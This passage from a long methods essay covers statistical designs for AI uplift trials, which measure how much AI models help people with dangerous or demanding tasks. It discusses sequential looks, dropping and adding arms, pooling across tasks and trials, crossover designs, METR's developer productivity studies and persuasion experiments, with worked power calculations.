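The money then grows by a typical 5.7 percent per pair and takes about 54 pairs to reach 20 dollars. If the trial has to end after 75 pairs, its power is roughly 75 percent, compared with 91 percent for a single test at the end. Sokolova and Sokolov find a similar gap in simulations with 20 looks: their betting method had 72.3 percent power and a group sequential design had 86.1 percent. With continuous monitoring, the betting method had the advantage.

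Uplift trials rarely need the freedom to check results at any time. A group sequential design is the better choice when researchers can agree in advance on two or three looks at the data. Anytime-valid methods make more sense when a trial has no fixed end, or when a developer will see the results as they come in and might act on them.

### Dropping arms

Patrick Royston, Mahesh Parmar and colleagues developed multi-arm multi-stage trials, which apply interim analyses to several treatments at once. To stay in the trial, each treatment has to pass a threshold in a comparison with the shared control arm, and the thresholds usually become stricter at later stages. An early stage can use an outcome that can be measured sooner than the main one.

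STAMPEDE, a trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer, is the best-known example of a design that drops and adds arms. It opened in 2005 with a control arm and five treatment arms. The investigators compared the arms in the early stages on how long patients went without the disease getting worse, and in the later analysis on survival. In 2011 they closed two arms that included the drug celecoxib, which was not helping enough, and opened a new arm for abiraterone. They later found that abiraterone and docetaxel, one of the original treatments, both prolonged survival.

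The threshold for staying in the trial can be low. The calculations in *A preplanned multi-stage platform trial for discovering multiple superior treatments* (2023) use a threshold of zero, so any treatment doing better than the control stays. In an uplift trial with 15 people per arm at the first look, this rule would drop a useless tool about half the time. It would drop a tool that raised the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent about 9 percent of the time.

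A stricter alternative is to keep only the best arms. Sokolova and Sokolov describe AWARD-5, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide that started with seven doses and selected two without pausing enrollment.

### A worked case with 150 people and four tools

Suppose researchers have 150 people to test four tools against a control arm. A fixed design puts 30 people in each arm. A two-stage design starts with 15 people in each arm. The researchers then keep only the control arm and the tool with the most successes, and split the remaining 75 people between them, so each of the two arms finishes with about 52 people.

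If only one tool works, the trial may drop it at the first stage. The working tool averages 6.1 successes among 15 people, while each ineffective tool averages 2.8. But the highest count among the three ineffective tools averages 4.1, and sometimes it exceeds the working tool's count. If ties are broken at random, the working tool passes the first stage 79 percent of the time, so the trial's power cannot exceed 79 percent.

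The final test must allow for the selection, because the surviving tool was probably lucky in the first stage. However, only two sevenths of its final data come from that stage, and the researchers make only one final comparison. A threshold of about 1.97 standard errors keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 percent, compared with 2.16 for Dunnett's test on four arms. The final standard error is

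√[(0.153 + 0.241)/52.5] = 0.087

The overall chance of surviving and then passing the final test is about 59 percent, compared with the fixed design's power of 39 percent. Even with Bonferroni's threshold for four tools in the final test, which would be unnecessarily strict, the two-stage design would have about 51 percent power.

| Chance of a significant result | Fixed design, 30 per arm, Dunnett | Two-stage design |
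|---|---|---|
| For the working tool, if only one works | 39% | 59% |
| For at least one tool, if all four work equally well | 74% | 84% |
| For any particular tool, if all four work equally well | 39% | 21% |

The main drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the two-stage design can give a significant result for one tool at most. If all four work, each has only a one-in-four chance of reaching the second stage, and the trial ends with results from just 15 people for each of the others. The standard error for a dropped tool is about 16 percentage points, so a large uplift remains possible. A developer whose model is dropped early should not treat this as evidence that the model is safe.

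The design therefore suits a government that wants to know whether any available tool is dangerous. It is a poor fit for four companies that each need an answer about their own model, unless the trial keeps every arm that passes a low threshold, which would require more participants.

### How much the winner's estimate exaggerates

The surviving tool's first-stage results are too high on average because the researchers picked it for having high results. If no tool works, the leader will seem to raise success by 10.6 percentage points at the end of the first stage. Adding the second-stage participants reduces the error to about 3.0 points in the final estimate. If all four tools work equally well, the final estimate is about 3.7 points too high. If only one tool works and it survives, the error is about 1 point, because that tool usually survives by being better rather than by luck.

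Requiring significance causes a larger error. When only one tool works and it passes the final test, its estimated improvement averages about 26 points, compared with a true improvement of 21.6. In the fixed design, the average significant estimate for that tool is about 33 points, because the difference must be larger to reach significance in a smaller arm. Dropping arms adds some selection bias, but here it reduces the total exaggeration.

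Researchers can also remove the selection bias by estimating the tool's success rate from its second-stage participants only. They can still use everyone in the control arm, because they didn't use its results to choose among the tools. The standard error rises from 8.7 to 9.7 percentage points, which seems acceptable, and a trial could report both estimates.

### Which uplift trials could use these designs

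An interim analysis saves participants only if some of them have not started yet. While the researchers wait for results, more people join, and stopping the trial cannot undo their participation. Their number is roughly

extra people = people joining per week × weeks from joining to result

*Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* calculates the average size of a trial in which 75 more people enroll before the interim results are ready. The same trial with a single analysis would need 290 people, so the delay cancels much of the possible reduction in sample size.

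Hong and colleagues randomized all 153 people in their eight-week laboratory trial in one batch, so an interim analysis could not have reduced the number of participants. It could have shortened the trial, but few people, if any, would have completed the core sequence by the midpoint. The analysis would therefore have needed another outcome, such as a step that comes before the trial's milestones and predicts the final result.

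Spreading out enrollment would not have helped much unless it was very slow. If ten people started each week, there would be enough time for 80 more to join between the 75th person starting and finishing, so all 150 would have started before the first look. At two people a week, only 16 more would join in that time, but enrollment alone would take almost a year and a half.

Short tasks suit these designs far better than long ones. Each person in OpenAI's trial of 100 people needed at most five hours, so researchers could run the sessions in batches, grade the answers and then decide whether to continue. Grading would be the main delay. In the RAND trial, the experts met for two days to discuss their scores, and they would have had to meet again for each look at the data or grade without a meeting. Two looks are probably enough for most trials that depend on expert graders.

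A group sequential design allows a trial to stop early, which reduces the average number of participants if a model has a clear effect. This serves OpenAI's aim of exposing as few people as possible to dangerous tasks. Dropping arms does not reduce the number of participants by itself, but it makes the results more reliable for the same number of participants.

Someone independent should review the interim results. Medical trials use a data and safety monitoring board whose members have no stake in the outcome and keep their discussions confidential. In an uplift trial, the graders and the people who run the sessions should not know which arm is ahead, and a developer should not be able to stop the trial when the interim results look reassuring.

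### Adding new models to a running trial

In a platform trial, treatments join and leave over time while a control arm keeps running, so each new treatment can use the existing staff, tasks and procedures. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, the REMAP-CAP trial of pneumonia treatments began enrolling COVID-19 patients within two days of the pandemic declaration. It eventually randomized more than 24,000 people across 66 interventions in 15 countries. The breast cancer platform I-SPY 2 has tested 23 investigational therapies.

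These designs could suit AI trials because new models can be released while a trial is running. Luca Righetti writes in his post for METR that four new frontier models came out during his team's laboratory trial. He mainly proposes running detailed trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can apply to every release. In a footnote, he also suggests, without working out a design, a "continuous" trial for periods that require constant evidence. Researchers would recruit new participants and observe their performance as new models come out.

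A trial could keep three arms open: the internet alone, the previous model and the newest model. Each new model would replace the older of the two. Suppose that 100 people join and one new model is released each quarter, and that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 33 people in each arm, the direct comparison of the two models has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the trial had only a control arm and the newest model, with 50 people in each, researchers would have to compare the models' uplifts across two quarters, with a standard error of 5.7 points. Keeping the previous model open for one more quarter therefore makes the comparison between models more precise with the same number of people, but makes the comparison of each model with the internet less precise.

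A continuous trial still takes time to produce results. If the task lasts eight weeks, a newer model might be available before the last participants finish. Righetti notes that his twice-yearly schedule makes sense only if developers can at least partly reverse a release decision, for example by tightening a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. The same limit applies to a continuous trial, which could not protect against a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

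### Changing a model during the trial

Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to their bundle arm on days 28 and 35 of the 39 sessions, so participants could use them for about twelve and five sessions respectively. Everyone in the arm got each new model on the same day, which kept the comparison with the control arm fair. Paskov and colleagues make the general point that a trial still gives a valid result if a change reaches all participants alike, but the result is for a changing system over a particular period.

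This works less well when people join at different times. Someone who started in June would have mostly older models and someone who started in August mostly newer ones, so the arm's average would depend on the pace of recruitment. Interim analyses are also harder, because the arm that looked best at the first stage might not contain the same tools at the second. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of each model for the length of a study. That guarantee is close to a requirement for a trial that drops or adds arms.

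### The danger of old control participants

In a platform trial, researchers can compare a new arm with two kinds of control participants. Concurrent controls joined while the arm was open and could have been assigned to it, while non-concurrent controls joined before it opened. Using both makes the comparison more precise, but random assignment no longer protects it against bias from changes over time.

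Suppose that 50 people join the control arm in each half of a trial, and another 50 use a new model in the second half. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing the model group with only the second-half controls gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Adding the first-half controls reduces it to 3.5 points. But if control scores have risen by d points between the two halves, the combined control average is d/2 points too low, which inflates the model's estimated uplift by the same amount.

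The combined comparison has a smaller average squared error only if the change is less than 4 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level would produce a false positive 14 percent of the time if the change were 4 points, and 31 percent of the time if it were 8 points. The researchers could easily miss a change large enough to matter, because the difference between two groups of 50 controls has a standard error of 4 points.

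Changes of this size are plausible. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that someone with no experience of generative AI might get little from it at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Blocking AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, keeps the control arm's tools more stable from year to year, but it cannot remove what participants learned before they joined.

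Reusing an old model arm is even riskier, because practice with chatbots directly affects how much people get out of a model. If participants have become better at using AI, a newer model will seem more helpful than an older one even if the two are equally good. Anthropic appears to have reused its Claude Opus 4.6 results this way when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The two reports were only about two months apart, which limits the problem, but reusing results after a year or two would be hard to defend.

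Statisticians can adjust for changes over time if another arm stays open throughout the trial. Suppose 50 people use an older model in each half. If their average score rises by 4 points between halves, the analysis can assume that control scores rose by 4 points too and add 4 points to the scores of the first-half controls. Including these corrected scores reduces the standard error for the new model from 4.0 to about 3.7 points, roughly half the reduction from including them uncorrected.

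The correction assumes that time affects every arm equally. In an uplift trial, participants' growing skill with AI would raise scores in the model arms but hardly at all in an internet-only arm. If model users improved by 4 points and control participants did not, the adjusted analysis would understate the new model's uplift by about 1 point. Because using older controls would introduce this small error for only a modest gain in precision, the main analysis should use concurrent controls, with older ones in a secondary analysis.

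### Shifting participants towards the better arm

Response-adaptive allocation changes the odds of assignment as results come in, so that more people join the arms that are doing well. In 1933, William Thompson proposed assigning each patient to a treatment with a probability equal to the current estimated probability that it is the best. Supporters like that more patients get the better treatment during the trial. Critics, including the biostatisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, argue that it offers little benefit over fixed allocation. In a two-arm trial with equally variable outcomes, a 3-to-1 split needs a third more people than an equal split for the same precision. Changing the odds over time also mixes the treatment's effect with any change in the participants. If later recruits are more skilled and most of them join the AI arm, the AI will look better than it is. The ethical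 argument for giving more people the better treatment is also weak in uplift trials, because participants don't need the AI to get well. In a trial of a dangerous task, this method would give more people the tool that most helps them do harm.

### What regulators expect

Drug regulators accept adaptive designs if researchers plan them in advance. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, the FDA's 2019 guidance requires researchers to control false positives and protect the trial's integrity. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules between countries, released a draft guideline on adaptive designs called E20. Under the draft, companies should justify the design, limit the chance of wrong conclusions, estimate effects reliably and keep interim results confidential. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which many adaptive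 trials use. It describes setting success criteria by calibrating the false positive rate, interpreting the probability of an effect directly, or weighing the consequences of different decisions.

These documents do not apply to uplift trials, but developers can easily adopt their main requirements. Before the first participant starts, a developer can register the number of looks at the data, the thresholds, the rule for dropping or adding arms, and how it will estimate the winning arm's effect. Because the developer usually hopes for a null result, it should also register how small the upper bound on uplift must be before the trial may stop for lack of an effect.

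## Pooling across tasks, people and studies

Researchers can also make a trial more precise without recruiting more participants. They can give each participant several tasks, have each participant work both with and without AI, or analyze related results together. These methods work well for questions about averages, such as whether AI helps people with a certain kind of work, but help much less with questions about one particular model.

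### Several tasks per person

Suppose each person attempts m tasks and the analyst compares the arms on people's average scores. If scores on a single task have variance σ² and any two scores from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of a person's average is

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.44σ², so the five tasks give about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. In the earlier example of 50 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, the minimum detectable effect falls from 11.2 to 7.4 points. A trial with one task would need about 227 people instead of 100 to reach 7.4 points.

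The table shows how many independent tasks a person's average is worth.

| Tasks per person | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The gain levels off because a capable person tends to do well on everything. Five tasks also take five times as long as one. If participants' hours are the main cost, it is cheaper to recruit 2.3 times as many people and give each of them one task. Extra tasks make more sense when each new person is expensive to recruit and train, or when researchers want to keep down the number of people who work on a dangerous subject. If adding a person costs c₁ and each task costs c₂, the most efficient number of tasks per person is

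m = √[(c₁/c₂)(1 − ρ)/ρ]

If recruiting and training a person costs as much as four tasks and the correlation is 0.3, this gives about three tasks.

Averaging works best when AI helps with all the tasks. Suppose it adds 10 points on one task out of five and nothing on the others. The average then rises by only 2 points, and a trial with 50 people per arm has about an 11 percent chance of detecting the rise. Testing each task separately would give a 47 percent chance of detecting the 10-point effect, even after a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

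### Many answers from few people

The February 2026 study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* collected many answers from a small number of participants. Novices worked on eight biology benchmarks with either the internet alone or a set of models that included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4.

Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds spent two months on the six benchmarks with written or multiple-choice questions, using AI on every other question. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on the two benchmarks with long coding tasks. The organizers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one condition, and most did a single task. Judging by the listed number of participants per question, the ten people gave about 400 answers and the 47 gave about 60.

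People with AI did better than people without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. They scored 28 percent on one set of virology questions, compared with 5 percent without AI, and 78 percent on one coding task, compared with 17 percent. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The researchers describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose only about 3.5-fold.

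The 400 answers don't make this a trial of 400 people. If each of the ten had worked in only one condition, and any two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, their answers would have been worth only about 32 independent ones. Alternating between conditions largely avoids this problem, because a person's general skill affects the answers in both conditions and cancels out of the difference. But the benefit of AI also differs between people, and more answers from the same people cannot average out that variation. With n people giving m answers each, half of them with AI,

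variance of the average uplift = τ²/n + 4σ²(1 − ρ)/(nm)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true uplift from person to person. Suppose τ is 10 points, single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and ρ is 0.1. Ten people giving 40 answers each produce a standard error of 4.3 points. Forty people giving ten answers each produce 3.3 points from the same number of answers. Even if the ten people gave 160 answers each, the standard error would still be 3.5 points.

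The researchers partly accounted for repeated answers with mixed models, which give each participant and each question its own baseline, so that a strong participant or an easy question does not count as new evidence each time it appears. When a mixed model could not be fitted, they used standard errors that allow for correlation within each person. They describe using these methods for measures of how people worked and wrote, such as answer length and expressions of frustration. For accuracy, they say only that the figure was adjusted for variability. If that adjustment left out differences in how much AI helped each person, the interval is too narrow for novices in general.

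The uplift is large enough that its direction is hardly in doubt for questions like these. Its size is less certain, because ten people produced the results on six of the benchmarks and some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models. The alternation between conditions was also predictable, so participants could have saved a suitable question for the condition with AI. Drawing the condition at random for each question would have prevented this.

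### Pooled results in the laboratory trial

Because so few people completed the core sequence in the eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one model. In this model, a person's chance of success depends on the task's difficulty, the person's skill and the effect of AI on that task. The model estimates a separate effect of AI for each task and how much these effects vary. It pulls each estimate towards the average effect, more strongly when the task provides little data. This method is called partial pooling, and it falls between assuming that AI has the same effect on every task (complete pooling) and analyzing each task alone (no pooling).

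Partial pooling raised the estimated ratio of success rates for the core sequence from 0.79 in the raw data to 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is about half as wide as the original, and narrowing it that much without pooling would take nearly four times as many participants. However, the extra information comes from the other tasks, and it reverses the estimated direction of AI's effect. It is relevant only if AI's effect on an easy task is a good guide to its effect on a hard one.

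The model's estimate for a typical task is a 1.42-fold increase, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a prediction for a new task of the same general kind, so the interval covers both the uncertainty about the average effect and the variation between tasks. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps with such a task.

Hong and colleagues also tested how well four versions of the model predicted held-out results. Allowing for individual skill improved the prediction score from about −363 to −309, but linking AI's effects across tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0. There is therefore clear evidence that some participants were better than others, but little evidence on whether linking the effects is justified. The versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

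The second analysis used ordinal outcomes, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. Their model estimates one odds ratio per task, which applies to reaching or passing any step. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The AI arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the end of the cloning task.

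Ordinal outcomes can greatly increase power when final success is rare. For a one-sided test with 80 percent power, the approximate number of people per arm is

n = 6 × 6.18/[(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)]

where OR is the odds ratio and each p is the share of participants, averaged over the two arms, who finish at a particular level. If people are spread evenly over five levels, detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 80 people per arm. Using only final success, with a base rate of 6.6 percent, it takes about 315.

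However, this calculation assumes that AI improves the odds equally at every step. A model could help many people begin a task without helping anyone finish it, and an ordinal analysis could then find a strong effect that indicates little about danger. The recount of the cloning materials by Rodriguez and colleagues showed that the quality of the steps matters too. The 21 favorable steps are also not independent, since the same people worked on every task and had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones.

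Neither analysis was among the trial's prespecified outcomes, and the researchers turned to the pooled model after low success rates limited the main analysis. They could have chosen any of several reasonable models and definitions of progress, so the results are better used for planning than as a test. In a new trial, researchers could register the steps and the model in advance, and give more weight to steps that predict final success.

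### Partial pooling across tool arms

Researchers can apply the same method to a trial with several models or tools. Suppose 150 people take part in a trial with a control arm and four tool arms, so that each arm has 30 people, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The tools' true uplifts vary around their average with a standard deviation, τ, of 3 points. The partially pooled estimate for a tool is

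average of the tools + w × (tool's own result − average of the tools)

where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). Here w is 9/(9 + 13.3), or about 0.4, so each estimate keeps 40 percent of its distance from the average.

| Tool | Observed uplift over control (points) | Partially pooled estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 6.2 |
| C | 7 | 7.0 |
| D | 14 | 9.8 |

Tool D's estimate falls the most, which corrects some of the exaggeration that comes from picking a winner.

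Partial pooling reduces the standard error of one tool's uplift only from 5.2 to 4.5 points, and even the average uplift of the four tools has a standard error of 4.1 points. The gain is limited because all of these comparisons use the same 30 control participants, and pooling the tool arms does not reduce the random error in the control arm.

A larger control arm makes the estimate of average uplift more precise. If 75 people have the internet alone and the other 75 are divided among the four tools, the standard error of the average uplift falls to 3.3 points, and its minimum detectable effect falls from 11.4 to 9.1 points. The standard error for comparing one tool with the control stays at 5.2 points, because the larger control arm exactly makes up for the smaller tool arm. Comparisons between tools become less precise, as their standard error rises from 5.2 to 6.5 points. This allocation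 suits a trial whose main question is whether tools like these help at all.

Partial pooling can hide one exceptional tool. Suppose three tools add 2 points and the fourth adds 20. If the analyst assumes that τ is 3, the estimate for the fourth tool will average only about 12 points, while the estimates for the others will average almost 5. Estimating τ from the data would reduce the problem, but four arms provide little information about τ. Even if τ is 3 points, a simple estimate of it will be zero nearly four times in ten, and the model will then estimate the same uplift for all four tools.

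For a safety decision, researchers should publish each tool's unpooled estimate beside the pooled one. They can also use a statistical model that allows for occasional outliers, which pulls extreme results less strongly toward the average. They should decide beforehand which tools to pool. Four general chatbots probably have similar effects, but a chatbot and a specialized biology program may not.

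### Letting each person use several tools

In a crossover trial, everyone works both with and without AI, in random order and on different tasks. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in general skill. If a person's two scores have correlation ρ, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a parallel trial, in which each person works in only one condition. With a correlation of 0.3, 35 people give the same precision as 100 in a parallel trial, and with 0.5, 25 are enough. Because each person does two tasks, total working time falls by less, 30 and 50 percent respectively.

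The advantage of having each person use every tool grows with the number of tools. Suppose 100 people each do five tasks, one with the internet alone and one with each of four tools, and the organizers balance the order and the pairing of tasks with tools. With a correlation of 0.3, the minimum detectable effect for each tool is about 6.6 points, compared with about 11.7 points if each person stayed in one of five arms for all five tasks. Adding a tool does not make the other comparisons less precise if everyone has time for another task.

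If someone works with a model first and then without it, their second score may include skills they learned from the model. Suppose the true uplift is 10 points, and people who start with AI keep 4 of them afterwards. If half of the participants start with AI, that half will show a difference of only 6 points, and the trial will estimate the uplift at 8.

Such carryover is hard to detect. In the 35-person crossover, the carryover estimate has a standard error of about 11 points, so the researchers could easily miss a carryover of 4 points. They could compare only the scores from the first task, but that would turn the study into a parallel trial of 35 people with a minimum detectable effect of about 19 points.

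Crossovers work best for short, unrelated questions. They work poorly for long laboratory trials because participants cannot unlearn a technique before they switch. A crossover needs fewer participants in total, but it gives all of them access to the model, which is a concern when the task is dangerous.

### METR's trials of software developers

A METR trial shows the strengths of within-person designs and how they can fail. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, so the trial tested a bundle of tools.

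The developers completed 246 tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial could reliably detect a slowdown of about 25 percent or a time saving of about 20 percent.

The trial would have been much less sensitive if the researchers had instead put eight developers in each arm for the whole trial. Even if the correlation between completion times from the same developer had been only 0.1 after adjustment for difficulty, the trial could have reliably detected only slowdowns of at least about 45 percent or time savings of at least about 31 percent.

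The developers' predictions also made the trial more precise. Without adjustment, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI. But by chance, the tasks assigned to AI were somewhat harder. Developers had predicted that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Adjusting for the predictions reduced the estimate to 19 percent. Adjusting for a measure that has correlation r with the outcome reduces the variance to 1 − r² of its original value. The predictions had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so the adjustment may have improved precision as much as adding 50 to 70 percent more tasks would have.

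An ability test before random assignment brings a similar benefit. The laboratory trial gave a reasoning test of this kind, but only at the end. A test that correlates at 0.5 with the final score increases power as much as recruiting a third more participants, and it causes no carryover because nobody has used the AI yet. Participants' own reports of earlier experience with biology and language models are a poor substitute, since Hong and colleagues found that they did not predict success in cell culture.

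The 246 tasks came from 16 developers. Becker and colleagues based their main interval on variation between tasks, and allowing for similarity among each developer's tasks gave similar results. Resampling the developers as well as their tasks gave somewhat wider intervals. An interval for the effect on these 16 developers only needs to account for variation between tasks, but one for developers in general must also account for differences in how much AI helps each developer. If the effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of about 20 percent, the interval for developers in general would run from about −1 to 43 percent.

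In August 2025, METR began a second study with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more). They consider these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

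Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which probably made the problem worse. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR therefore thinks the study probably understates the benefit of AI (METR, 2026). More tasks would not have corrected this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from missing tasks.

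*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates that AI saved 6 percent of the time overall, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. The last figure would be far larger if each developer's effect were estimated only from that person's tasks. With about 14 tasks each and as much random variation as in the first trial, the luckiest of 57 developers would seem to save more than half the time even if AI helped everyone equally.

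METR has considered several changes, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to a single condition for all their tasks. That would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI, but it would reduce statistical power and make refusals to take part a bigger problem.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone up to eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

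Because nobody has to work without AI, this design removes the main reason that developers refused to take part. It also tests whether a newer model helps more than an older one. However, comparing different people brings back the noise from differences in skill, and the speed-up applies to only one task. The design also cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Combining separate trials

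Meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. If every trial estimates the same effect, three trials of 100 people are as informative as one trial of 300. If the true effect differs from trial to trial with a standard deviation of τ, the average of K equally precise trials has the standard error

√[(τ² + s²)/K]

where s is the standard error of each trial. The table compares three ways to use 300 people, with scores that have a standard deviation of 20 points.

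| Design | Standard error if the effect is always the same (points) | Standard error for the average effect if τ is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of 300 people | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Three trials of 100 people | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Six trials of 50 people | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Several small trials can estimate the average effect across different tasks and groups of people better than one large trial can. But they cost more to set up, and each has low statistical power on its own, so the researchers need to agree on the combined analysis beforehand.

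The pooled tasks also have to be similar enough for their average to be meaningful. People with AI had about 0.8 times the odds of completing the core laboratory sequence and about 4.2 times the odds of answering the biology questions correctly. An average of these two figures would describe neither kind of work. Pooling trials of laboratory skills separately from trials of written questions would be more useful.

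Existing trials are hard to combine because they use different tasks, scales and control conditions. A meta-analysis can divide each effect by the standard deviation of participants' scores, but this makes an effect look larger when the participants are more alike. Shared tasks, grading instructions and rules about AI use in the control arm would solve much of this problem. For dangerous subjects, a trusted organization would have to keep the tasks confidential.

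Shared tasks would also help researchers plan. The control arm's five successes in the core laboratory sequence are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 15 percent. If two more trials found the same rate in control groups of the same size, pooling all three would narrow the range to about 4 to 11 percent. Each trial would still need its own controls, because people and tools change over time.

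Unpublished results are another obstacle. Paskov and colleagues, for example, thought three studies were unlikely to be published. If developers withhold trials that find a large uplift, a meta-analysis of published trials will make AI look safer than it is. Registering every trial and giving unpublished results to a trusted reviewer would reduce this bias without making hazardous details public.

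Joint funding can avoid some of these problems by paying for one larger trial. The laboratory trial had grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and staff from six AI developers helped with its design and operations. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The same arrangement could support separate arms for several developers' models, all sharing one control arm and one set of graders. The developers would have to agree beforehand to publish each model's result, since a company might prefer a bundle arm that does not report its model separately.

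### Persuasion experiments

Many of these compromises are unnecessary when each participant costs little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied how chatbots change people's political views. In such experiments, a participant can talk to a model online and answer questions about an issue in one short session. Researchers don't need a laboratory or expert graders, and they can recruit enough people to compare many models.

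Suppose an experiment of this kind has 20 model arms and a control arm, with 1,000 people in each arm. It could detect an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations for any single model with 80 percent power, even after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons. The 21,000 participants would cost $105,000 at an illustrative $5 per person, or about $260 million at the eight-week laboratory trial's average cost per participant.

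Uplift researchers can copy part of this approach by giving short online tasks to thousands of people and using the results to choose models for a longer trial. But a short task cannot measure whether someone can keep a laboratory procedure going for weeks, and the model that is best at changing opinions may not be best at helping a novice in the laboratory.
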